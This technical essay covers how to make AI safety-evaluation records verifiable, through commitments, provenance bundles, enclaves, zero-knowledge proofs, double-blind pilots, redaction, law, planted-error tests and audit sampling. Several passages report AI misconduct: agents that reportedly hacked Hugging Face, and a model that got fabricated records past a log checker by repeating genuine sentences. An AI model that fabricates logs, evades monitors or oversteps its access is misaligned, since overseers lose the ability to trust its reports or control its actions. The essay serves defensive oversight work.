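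Custody records could show that a sample had reached her bench and left it under the right number, but not that she had tested it. The evidence log helped to expose her for a different offence. In June 2011, she took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, and she later forged a colleague's initials to fill the gap. She had also reported far more tests than her colleagues for years, which her supervisors could have treated as a warning sign.

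An evaluation developer has the same problem with judges. A script that writes "safe" 2,000 times can give every verdict a valid identifier, a matching digest and a place in the hash chain. A real judge model would also leave 2,000 responses, each with an identifier and a token count that the provider can confirm. Human reviewers leave fewer traces, mainly reading times and quotations from the outputs. A dishonest reviewer can fake both by leaving each output open for a few minutes and copying a sentence from it. The developer therefore also needs to slip in some outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows.

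## Proving the record to an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator often has to judge a record that it can see only part of. The developer keeps the model's weights private because they are expensive to make and possibly dangerous to share. The evaluator may want to keep its prompts secret, since a developer who has seen a test can train on it, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that current methods serve evaluators particularly badly. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary interface hands over every prompt and gets answers from a model it can't inspect. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that such a test can't establish with high confidence that the answers came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model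 afterwards.

### Two halves of one attempt

Suppose an outside evaluator now runs the example, using the 400 prompts and labels it has written and a model supplied by the developer. The run takes place on a machine that neither side can inspect and that sends the outputs only to the evaluator. The evaluator has the prompts and outputs, the developer has the weights and settings, and neither has a complete record of any attempt.

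To match the halves later, both sides need the attempt's UUID and a way to refer to material they aren't allowed to read. An ordinary digest hides short or predictable text poorly. The developer could compute the digests of "safe" and "unsafe" and use them to read all 2,000 verdicts. Identical refusals would also have identical digests, so the developer could probably work out which attempts ended in a refusal.

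A *commitment* avoids this by mixing a random number, the *salt*, into the digest:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the text, $r$ is a fresh 32-byte salt for each item, and $H$ is a hash function. The evaluator can give $c$ to the developer without revealing $m$. Later it can *open* the commitment by handing over $m$ and $r$, and the developer can check that they produce $c$. In practice, the evaluator can't find a different text that produces $c$.

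For each attempt, the machine issues a signed receipt with the UUID, the attempt number, and the commitments or digests of the prompt, output, model and settings. The two sides then store:

| Item | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| UUID, attempt number and signed receipt | Copy | Copy |
| Prompt and output | Text, salts and commitments | Commitments |
| Label and rubric | Text, salts and commitments | Commitments, received before the run |
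| Verdict | Text, salt and commitment | Commitment, received before publication |
| Model weights | Digest | Files and digest |
| System prompt and settings | Commitment | Text, salt and commitment |

The model weights can be hashed without a salt because nobody can guess them, and an unsalted hash lets the evaluator check whether two tests used the same model.

If the developer holds 2,000 receipts and the evaluator's published rate covers 1,995 attempts, the UUIDs show which five are missing. If the evaluator's software shifts every output down by one row, the outputs no longer match the commitments in their receipts. If the developer disputes an unsafe verdict, the evaluator can either open that one attempt to the developer, after which it should retire that prompt from its set of 400, or show the attempt to an arbiter instead. The label commitments protect the developer by preventing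 the evaluator from tightening a label undetected after reading the outputs.

All this depends on who signs the receipts. If the developer's own server signs them, an outside evaluator has only the developer's word for the model digest in each receipt.

### Joining histories under ISO 23494

Biomedical researchers also have to join records from organisations that each see only part of a process. A tissue sample may pass from a hospital to a pathology laboratory, a biobank and a group that trains a model on its images. ISO 23494-2:2026 specifies a common provenance model for such histories. ISO (2026) published the standard in June, along with a first part on organisational roles and provenance management. *Toward a common standard for data and specimen provenance in life sciences* dates the original proposal to 2017, nine years earlier.

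*Lightweight Distributed Provenance Model for Complex Real–world Environments* (Wittner, Mascia and colleagues, 2022) presents the research behind the standard. Its example uses six PROV bundles to record the history from a prostate biopsy to the test of a model that detects tumours. Each organisation assembles its bundle at a fixed moment, such as the end of training, and doesn't change it afterwards, so the organisation can sign and archive it.

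*MIFE and MIFD*, a reporting scheme for fermentation experiments, summarises how a bundle connects to others. Each bundle has a *main activity*, whose inputs are *backward connectors* and whose outputs are *forward connectors*. Together these form the *provenance backbone*, to which further detail is attached. When a biobank sends out a sample, the biobank's forward connector and the recipient's backward connector refer to it by a shared identifier, which software can follow from one bundle to the next.

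In an earlier method, the sender added a link to its own history after handing the object over, but Wittner and colleagues note that this would invalidate the sender's signature. PROV has a mechanism for matching different names, but using it to link two bundles directly in both directions makes the history invalid. Shared identifiers avoid both problems if the organisations agree on them before they sign.

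Applied to the two-party example, the model would give four bundles:

| Author | Backward connectors | Main activity | Forward connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training checkpoint | Prepare the model | Model |
| Evaluator | Source material | Write the test | 400 prompts, 400 labels |
| Neutral machine | Model, 400 prompts | Run the attempts | 2,000 outputs |
| Evaluator | 2,000 outputs, 400 labels | Judge the outputs | 2,000 verdicts, unsafe rate |

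The backbone contains no sensitive information, so a regulator could trace the 10% rate to a particular model without permission to read any prompts. Wittner and colleagues also designed it to work when part of the chain is missing, which would help if the developer refused to release its bundle.

Organisations can choose how many connectors link their bundles. An evaluation needs one for each output, because a single connector for the whole log would allow the same mix-up as the sorted spreadsheet. Each connector should also carry a commitment or digest, since a shared identifier shows only that two organisations use the same name. The standard covers biotechnology and biomedicine, so an evaluator could borrow its design but couldn't claim compliance.

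### Signed statements with in-toto

A developer can make its claims about a run easier to check by signing them in a standard form. in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps by which software gets built, has a widely used format for such *attestations*. A statement names one or more files by digest and then makes a claim about them. This one, without the field that gives the format's version, concerns the example's log:

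```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "run-log", "digest": {"sha256": "5d10"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:safety-run:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "model_sha256": "a83e",
    "harness_sha256": "60bb",
    "plan_sha256": "17f4",
    "attempts": 2000,
    "unsafe": 200
  }
}
```

The developer puts the statement in a signed envelope. The evaluator's software can then check that the signature is valid, that the signer has authority over this step, and that the log it received has the digest 5d10. The software uses the `predicateType` to interpret the claim. in-toto also has a type for test results, but it lists tests as passed, failed or passed with warnings, which doesn't suit five attempts at one prompt.

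A signed claim can still be false. For example, if the harness sent the requests to an older model, the developer may sign the wrong model digest in good faith.

### Hardware that vouches for its software

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, can replace the developer's word with a chip's signature. It keeps data encrypted in memory while the software runs, and it signs a report of which software that is. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process:

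1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next one before handing over control.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair for secure connections. The report contains the public half along with the digests, and a key backed by the manufacturer signs it.
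4. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, which rules out an old report.
5. Each side compares the digests with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it sends its secrets over a connection tied to the temporary key.

The comparison in step 5 is useful only if someone can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same digests. Otherwise the evaluator knows that a fixed program is running but not what it does.

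The attestation report covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded later as data. To identify the model, the agreed program has to compute a digest of the weights it loads and include it in every receipt. It also has to record the attempts. An enclave can correctly run a badly written harness, even one that shuffles the verdicts.

The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer a serious objection to using it. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia measurements of less than 5% computing overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) attributes most of the slowdown on Nvidia's newer chips to causes that software and configuration changes can remove. With those changes, protected inference runs almost as fast as unprotected inference.

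Physical access to the machine is a bigger worry. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted keys that Intel machines use for attestation, using a device that sat between processor and memory and cost under $1,000 to build. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report. The machine should therefore be kept in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls.

### AVERI's double-blind pilot

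In August 2026, Google and several partners announced the first evaluation to use enclaves to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's private prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

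The AVERI test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, collected each side's code and data and ran nothing until both sides had approved it. In the intended design, either side may hide parts of its code, and a checker confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs.

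According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. No safety score was made public. The published result is that the evaluation method worked with assets both sides cared about. By contrast, a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

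Trask and colleagues describe several ways the pilot fell short of its design. Because Gemini needed some proprietary functions, AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

This last point weakens the protection. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. In this pilot, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI relied partly on Google to prevent its own access to the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state flatly that Google can't see the prompts. That is probably true of this pilot, but a more suspicious evaluator would want another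 company's cloud and an independent verifier.

The pilot is weaker as a provenance record. The technical report describes attestation of the software but no signed receipt for each attempt, and no check that the uploaded weights were those behind the public Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It also refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark and to violation criteria from version 1.4 without explaining how the two relate. Anyone repeating the method should export the receipts before the operators shut down the enclave. The party that launches the enclave can also switch it off at any time, so both sides need a list of the planned attempts.

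### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. For an evaluation, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each output, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given prompt. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights, and neither side has to trust a chip.

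The developer can prove the text's generation without proving each step separately, because one pass of the model over the finished text gives its prediction at every position. The proof can then show that each word fragment is the one the model would have produced. If generation involves some randomness, the developer must commit to the random seed in advance. Otherwise, the developer could try many seeds and keep the safest answer.

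These proofs are still slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, the roughly 12,000 model calls in the example would take 125 days on one processor. Later systems may be much faster, but the leading models are also much larger. The calculation inside a proof also typically uses whole numbers where the ordinary model uses decimals, so rounding can occasionally change an answer.

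The developer needs the prompt to compute the proof, so the evaluator has to reveal its test. The proof covers only the model's calculation. It doesn't show that a web search returned the results recorded in the log, that the public uses the committed model, or that the developer disclosed every attempt.

Rerunning a sample of attempts is often a cheaper alternative. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists recomputation alongside enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. A trusted third party could rerun 100 randomly chosen attempts on the committed weights and compare the outputs. If the developer had used another model for 5% of the 2,000 attempts, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those attempts ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). The comparison might still miss the substitution if both models gave the same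 answer to an easy prompt, and it requires the rerun to be exactly repeatable.

### Tang's proposal to reveal the model later

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a way to combine these methods in August 2026. *Safety cases we can check together* starts from the complaint that outsiders can't confirm that the model a laboratory tested is the one they use, or that the published transcript is complete. Tang proposes three steps:

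1. The developer includes a digest of each deployed model in the model's public identifier, and makes the model's answers exactly repeatable.
2. It runs the tests for its system card in a trusted execution environment, which permanently records the complete transcripts, the digests of the inputs and the attestation.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it, for example once public models are stronger on every risk being tracked.

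Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

If the developer in the example published its 10% rate this way and the model became public in 2029, anyone could check the digest, rerun the 2,000 attempts and compare the outputs with the transcripts. The proposal's greatest strength may be that the developer would know in 2026 that these checks were coming, and that a substitution nobody could detect at the time could still embarrass it later.

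The digest has less value before the weights are released, because users receive only text and a developer could publish one model's digest while serving another. Exact reruns are also difficult, since the same weights can give different answers on different chips or when a server handles several requests together. The digest would have to cover the system prompt and any safety filters, or a later rerun would test a different product. The release condition also requires somebody to decide when public models are stronger on every risk, and a company whose old weights still have commercial value would have a reason to dispute that decision.

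Tang's second step protects only the runs inside the enclave. Even a developer that registered its plan could first run the evaluation elsewhere and use the enclave only once it liked the result.

### Access, redactions and what evaluators may publish

Evaluators can also work inside the company and read the records directly. Outsiders then depend on what those evaluators may publish.

Under the October 2026 terms for METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the company can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

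The agreed scope of an investigation can limit what an outside evaluator learns as much as redaction can. MINT Research describes METR's August investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so no redaction was needed on that question.

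An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least assess the redactions. For its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had a version with five passages missing from the public one. Such passages can change a conclusion. In METR's October review of a later risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

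A commitment can mark a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Suppose the developer has the number of unsafe attempts redacted from the evaluator's report. If a plain digest replaced the number, a reader could hash every number from 0 to 2,000 and find the match almost instantly. A salted commitment reveals nothing about the number, but a court or regulator that later obtains the number and the salt can confirm that nobody changed the number after publication.

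The same method works inside a signed record. The developer computes a commitment for every field, signs the list of commitments, and then reveals only some fields and their salts. SD-JWT, an IETF standard for signed data, works much like this. In the example, a public record could show an attempt's UUID, model digest and verdict, but only the commitments for a dangerous prompt and output, and the signature would still verify.

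The public record should also give a reason for each redaction and identify who has read the original. A commitment can't show whether the redaction was justified, or even whether the hidden text is relevant. Both sides must keep the salt as carefully as the text, since losing the salt makes the commitment impossible to open.

### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what the evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Neither article requires a linked record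 of each attempt. The Act's rules on automatic logging don't require one either, because they cover high-risk systems in operation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further, but only for companies that sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model's release. Their report to the AI Office must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, with more on request. Evaluations should also be reproducible, and one way signatories can show this is to securely release data, code and details of the test environment to the AI Office. This is the closest that current European rules come to requiring companies to keep enough detail to replicate a test.

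Five samples won't reveal much about the links in a record. In the shuffled run described earlier, 18% of the verdicts disagreed with their outputs. Samples containing only inputs and outputs would look normal. Even with verdicts included, five random samples would miss every disagreement 37% of the time ($0.82^5$). An AI Office that wants to check the links should ask for a few hundred records with their labels and verdicts.

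California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law imposes no general duty to keep evaluation logs, so a transcript that was never part of a published document may fall outside the five-year rule.

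New York's RAISE Act no longer appears to contain the stronger rule for which it is often cited. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep information on their tests and results for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced much of that bill with text modelled on California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a compliance guide based on the 2025 bill is out of date.

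MINT Research reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Auditors will need records to examine, but AVERI believes such rules offer little guidance on how to give auditors secure access.

A developer who wants one policy for all these places could adopt the abandoned New York wording with the EU code's ten years as a minimum. The developer would still have to keep the original attempts, with their identifiers and verdicts, because repeating the test can't settle a dispute about the first run.

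## Testing which errors the safeguards catch

Detailed records are of little use if nobody notices when they are wrong. A developer can test its checks by planting known errors in a copy of a log and running the checks on that copy. An outside evaluator can ask for the same test before relying on a supplier's records.

### Planting errors in a copy of the log

These changes to the log of 2,000 attempts cover the ten kinds of error described earlier:

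| Error | Change in the copy | Check that should notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict or label on the wrong attempt | Exchange the verdict entries of the fourth and fifth answers to the drug question | Digest stored with the verdict against the output's digest |
| 2. Old output counted as new | Give the fifth attempt the fourth one's output and response identifier | Search for repeated response identifiers |
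| 3. Wrong model or setting | Put an older model's name in one provider response | Model requested against model that answered |
| 4. Logged text differs from the real text | Delete a sentence from a logged prompt but not from the raw request | Logged messages against the raw request |
| 5. Missing attempts | Delete 20 attempts and adjust the totals | UUIDs in the log against the plan |
| 6. Wrong label or rubric version | Restore version 1 of the drug question's label | Label's digest against the file fixed before the run |
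| 7. Judge saw other text | Put a session title in a stored grading prompt, with a matching digest | Digest of the text the judge read against the output's digest |
| 8. Score changed without trace | Change one "unsafe" to "safe" with no edit entry | Log's digest against the one timestamped after the run |
| 9. Environment differs from its description | Add a connection to a public address to a sandbox's network log | Network log against "no internet access" |
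| 10. Verdict invented or mistaken | Write "safe" for ten outputs without calling the judge | Judge's response identifiers against the provider's list |

The developer should recompute the copy's digests after every change except the one to a score. Otherwise the seal will flag every change to the log, and the test won't show whether the other checks work. In practice, most of these errors happen before anyone seals the log.

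Some errors need to be tested in two versions. The digest comparison should fail if the developer swaps two whole verdict entries, but it will pass if the developer swaps only the words "safe" and "unsafe", as in the sorted spreadsheet.

Whoever plants the errors should keep the list of them from the checker. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the software that injects faults into agents' tool and model calls writes each fault to a separate record and never to the trace that the detector reads. A planted error also has to change the data. Most verdicts in the example are "safe", so swapping two at random would usually change nothing.

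The copy also needs harmless changes, such as a documented correction, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score. *EnvOS* (2026), a test system for agents that operate computers, used nine corruptions that its checker had to reject and two changes that it had to accept. The checker handled all eleven correctly, but the system's developers chose the examples, so the result gives no detection rate for unfamiliar errors. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), on image-generation workflows, used a much larger share of harmless changes, with 446 of them and 48 candidate faults for one kind of fault. In that kind of fault, an input is reconnected to an output of the right type but the wrong origin, as when a verdict is attached to the wrong attempt.

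Editing a finished file can't show how the harness behaves in a crash. *RSIHub* (2026), a framework for improving agents automatically, tested this by stopping runs mid-evaluation. To pass, the software had to preserve the old attempt and certify exactly one retry, which it did in all 60 trials.

A checker can also report success without examining anything. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes an outside engineer who replaced the contents of an evidence file with the word "null". Hill's verifier passed the file because it had nothing to compare and so found no mismatch. Hill then disabled the verifier's rejection rules one at a time, and for about two thirds of them, no test failed. This proportion comes from one person's software, but other developers can easily use the same method. An empty log is a good test to include, and for each rule,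 the developer should plant an error that only that rule catches and confirm that the test fails when the rule is off.

### Ten errors against three traditions

The next table assumes that the developer applies each tradition fully. This means that lineage meets the five requirements given earlier, the PROV history passes a standard validator, and custody includes a seal on each attempt as it ends, an outside timestamp and a log of transfers. The marks follow from how the mechanisms work and are not measured detection rates.

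| Error | Workflow lineage | W3C PROV | Chain of custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong attempt | Caught if the harness captures each verdict with its output | Caught if a local rule compares digests | Caught if the mix-up follows sealing |
| 2. Old output | Caught if the harness logs cache reads | Caught if a local rule finds two producers | Missed: sealed as new |
| 3. Wrong model | Caught if the provider names the model that answered | Missed: accepts any named model | Caught if the evaluator hashes the weights it loads |
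| 4. Text differs | Caught if the harness keeps raw requests | Missed: describes only the logged text | Caught if a second recorder exists |
| 5. Missing attempts | Caught: the plan lists them | Caught if a local rule counts attempts | Caught if the loss follows sealing |
| 6. Wrong label version | Caught if inputs carry version numbers | Missed: either version is valid | Caught if the developer sealed the labels before the run |
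| 7. Judge saw other text | Caught if the harness captures the judge's input | Caught if a local rule compares digests | Missed: both texts are intact |
| 8. Untraced score change | Missed: happens outside the workflow | Missed: the new value is equally valid | Caught: the digest changes |
| 9. Wrong environment | Missed: repeats the intended setup | Missed: checks only statements | Missed: seals the description as written |
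| 10. Invented or mistaken verdict | Caught if no judge ran; mistakes missed | Missed: accepts any verdict | Missed: seals the verdict as given |

The PROV column has no unconditional catches because none of these errors necessarily makes the statements contradict each other. Its four conditional marks all depend on local rules. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) points out that PROV's constraints don't list which records should exist, so a checker can catch a missing attempt only if it has a separate reason to expect a record of it.

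An experiment confirms that a seal doesn't catch text that was already false when it was sealed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

None of the three traditions catches a wrong description of the environment, such as the one in the prompts for Anthropic's connected runs. The developer has to test the environment itself.

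All three safeguards also miss mistaken verdicts, because only someone who knows the right answer can find them. They can't detect when a provider changes a model's weights but keeps its name, unless the evaluator holds the weights or trusted hardware reports their digest.

### Measured tests of capture

Few researchers have measured how well recorders work. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks and kept a second ledger outside each harness, with one part logging traffic to and from the model and the other logging processes and file changes. The researchers then removed, changed or added one item in copies of the harnesses' records.

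In 84 runs for which the rules had been fixed in advance, comparing the records with the ledger exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. It also exposed an existing fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. SWE-agent had left out tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs because it rejects some replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading the records alone worked much less well. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% of altered records but 42% of clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones. This comparison is the best evidence so far for the second recording proposed earlier as a split specimen, though no task lasted longer than seven minutes.

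A model that knew the rules of the comparison got 35 fabrications past it by repeating genuine sentences from the same record. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. Evaluators should use the stricter rule, because a safety log with hundreds of identical refusals contains many genuine sentences to repeat.

In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured what each additional kind of check contributes. They studied systems that try a small model first and call a larger one if necessary. They planted faults including swapped cache entries, deleted retries, timeouts relabelled as successes, and "hidden reads", in which the software reads something it shouldn't, such as the correct answer, and leaves no trace in the log.

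| What the checker uses | Logged faults detected | Hidden reads detected | Bytes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, calls and cost | 0% | 0% | 184 |
| Required fields and their types | 36% | 0% | 1,206 |
| The same, plus digests | 57% | 0% | 1,542 |
| Full ledger, with order, reads and budget | 99.8% | 0% | 2,074 |
| Full ledger, plus replay | 99.8% | 99.8% | 2,248 |

The replay changes the hidden answer but keeps the software's permitted inputs and random choices the same. If the next action changes, the software must have used the answer. An evaluator that can repeat an attempt exactly could use the same test to check whether a reference label is leaking to the model. The same researchers created the checks and the faults, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of other people's faults. The faults mattered, because 34% of the conclusions changed when the researchers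 recomputed the corrupted comparisons from sound records.

Claims of complete capture depend on what the recorder's developers count. *NovaFabric* recorded every expected model and tool call in ten scenarios, but only 65% of the evidence the scenarios declared. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports a complete chain of identifiers for all 1,445 trials, but in failed trials those identifiers often had no code change or result to link to. Recorders can also represent the same event differently. *ProvMark* (2019) shows three systems producing three different graphs when the same file is renamed. A recorder should at least mark its gaps. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, does this for any step that exceeds its recording limits.

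### How many records to trace by hand

Software checks only the rules that someone has written, so a person should also trace a random sample of outputs to their prompts, labels and verdicts. If a share $p$ of the records has a broken link, one random record is sound with probability $1-p$. In a very large log, all $n$ records in the sample are sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% sure of finding at least one broken link, the auditor needs this to be at most 5%:

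$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$, this gives 298.1, so the auditor draws 299 records. For a log of 2,000 records, the auditor needs to draw only 277, because each sound record drawn raises the share of broken ones among the rest.

| Share of broken links | Sample from a very large log | Sample from 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 58 |
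| 1% | 299 | 277 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,553 |

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every broken link in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them needs to sample 598 records from a very large log to detect a fault that affects 1% of records. Comparing identifiers and digests should be more reliable than reading for signs of alteration, so the developer should give auditors the identifiers and digests.

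Errors often occur in clusters. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025), a paper on a research data transfer service, reports that corrupted files are rare but often come in bursts from faulty equipment. Suppose 100 worker processes each write a 20-attempt shard, or portion, of the log, and one faulty worker breaks all 20 of its links. A random sample of 277 records still has a 95% chance of finding the fault, but an auditor who saves time by reading 14 whole shards (280 records) has only a 14% chance. Drawing three records from every shard (300 records) is certain to find it. If the 20 broken links are instead scattered across 20 shards, this method has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

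If the developer publishes a rate for each run, each run needs its own sample. Spreading 277 records over ten runs of 2,000 records each leaves about 28 per run, and a sample that small would miss a fault affecting 1% of a run's records about three times in four.

The time needed depends on the tools. In the study by Quériaux and colleagues, people took an average of 56 seconds to find a fact about an evaluation in the raw files and 30 seconds in a dashboard. If tracing a record takes four such lookups, tracing 277 records would take about 17 hours with raw files or 9 hours with a dashboard.

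### Blind tests for judges

Forensic laboratories can catch mistaken and invented results by slipping made-up cases with known answers into an analyst's ordinary work. A national study in 1977 found that laboratories made more errors on these blind samples than on samples they knew were tests.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares the cases, such as a standard police kit containing blood with a known alcohol level. It submits them through the usual police channels, with requests in the names of officers who have agreed to this. The target is 5% of each section's completed cases.

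By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 blind cases and the laboratory had completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests. The programme is still running, and figures in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) indicate about 360 submissions in 2025.

Analysts spotted blind tests because the handwriting on some forms was too neat, several kits had consecutive case numbers, and one custody record showed that the quality division had handled the item. The centre gives analysts a gift card for each blind case they spot, charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, and uses their reasons to improve the samples.

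Besides testing analysts' skill, the programme can reveal errors in how requests are read and how test samples are prepared. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the centre added a third check. In another, the expected result was wrong because the quality division had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs.

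A perfect record also depends on which conclusions count as satisfactory. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report no false matches or false exclusions in 51 cases. But 225 of the 558 conclusions with a known answer, or 40%, were "inconclusive", which the centre accepts if the examiner's reasoning is sound. The researchers dropped another 12 conclusions because the invisible ink that identified the bullets was missing or had rubbed off.

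For the human review of 200 outputs in the example, a separate team could add ten planted outputs, five safe and five unsafe. It could take them from earlier runs where several readers had agreed on the verdict, or edit a real answer, for example by tripling the dose. Each one needs a UUID, a time and a format that don't stand out. The team should keep the correct verdicts elsewhere, with a note on how it obtained them, and remove the planted outputs before calculating the unsafe rate. If it left them in, the rate in the reviewed sample would rise from 10% to 11.9% (25 of 210).

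A reviewer who wrote "safe" every time would get five of the ten planted outputs wrong. The planted outputs also go through the same export, spreadsheet and import as the others. If someone shuffled the 210 verdicts, each unsafe planted output would have a 12% chance of getting an unsafe verdict, and the chance that all five did would be about one in 61,000. The planted outputs can therefore expose the sorting error that lineage did not reveal.

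Ten planted outputs give only a rough measure of a reviewer's accuracy. Someone who judges all ten correctly could still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of up to 26%. With 100 correct answers the limit falls to 3%, so the developer should combine results from several reviews. A model judge can easily assess 100 planted outputs along with the 2,000 real ones. These planted outputs should be unpublished, since a model may have seen public test items during training.

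### An acceptance checklist

Public reporting falls far short of basic requirements. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

In the checklist below, exploratory research needs only the items marked "all uses". A decision to release a model also needs those marked "release", and a disputed or legal claim needs all twelve items. Error numbers refer to the tables above, and costs are for the run of 2,000 attempts.

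| Requirement | Errors | Needed for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each attempt has a UUID, prompt identifier, attempt number and date | 1, 2, 5 | All uses | Under 1 MB |
| 2. Each call lists the model requested, the model that answered and the settings sent | 2, 3 | All uses | Up to 27 MB, at Hu and colleagues' rate |
| 3. Each verdict includes a digest of the text read and the judge, rubric and label versions | 1, 6, 7 | All uses | About 3 MB |
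| 4. Staff test the sandbox's limits from inside and keep network logs | 9 | All uses, if the model has tools | No published figure |
| 5. A plan lists every attempt before the run, and the log accounts for each one | 5 | Release | Under 1 MB |
| 6. The harness keeps every raw request and response | 3, 4 | Release | About 168 MB for requests; far more for long attempts |
| 7. The original log goes into write-once storage, and corrections are new entries | 8 | Release | One extra copy of the log |
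| 8. Software applies the local rules, and staff test each rule with a planted error | 1, 2, 5, 7 | Release | No published figure |
| 9. An independent person traces about 300 records, drawn from every shard | 1, 2, 4–7 | Release | Roughly 10 to 19 hours |
| 10. Planted outputs make up about 5% of what judges read | 1, 7, 10 | Release | 100 extra model judgments and 10 extra human ones |
| 11. An outside service timestamps the plan and the log's final digest | 5, 8 | Disputed claims | About a second to build and verify the hash chain |
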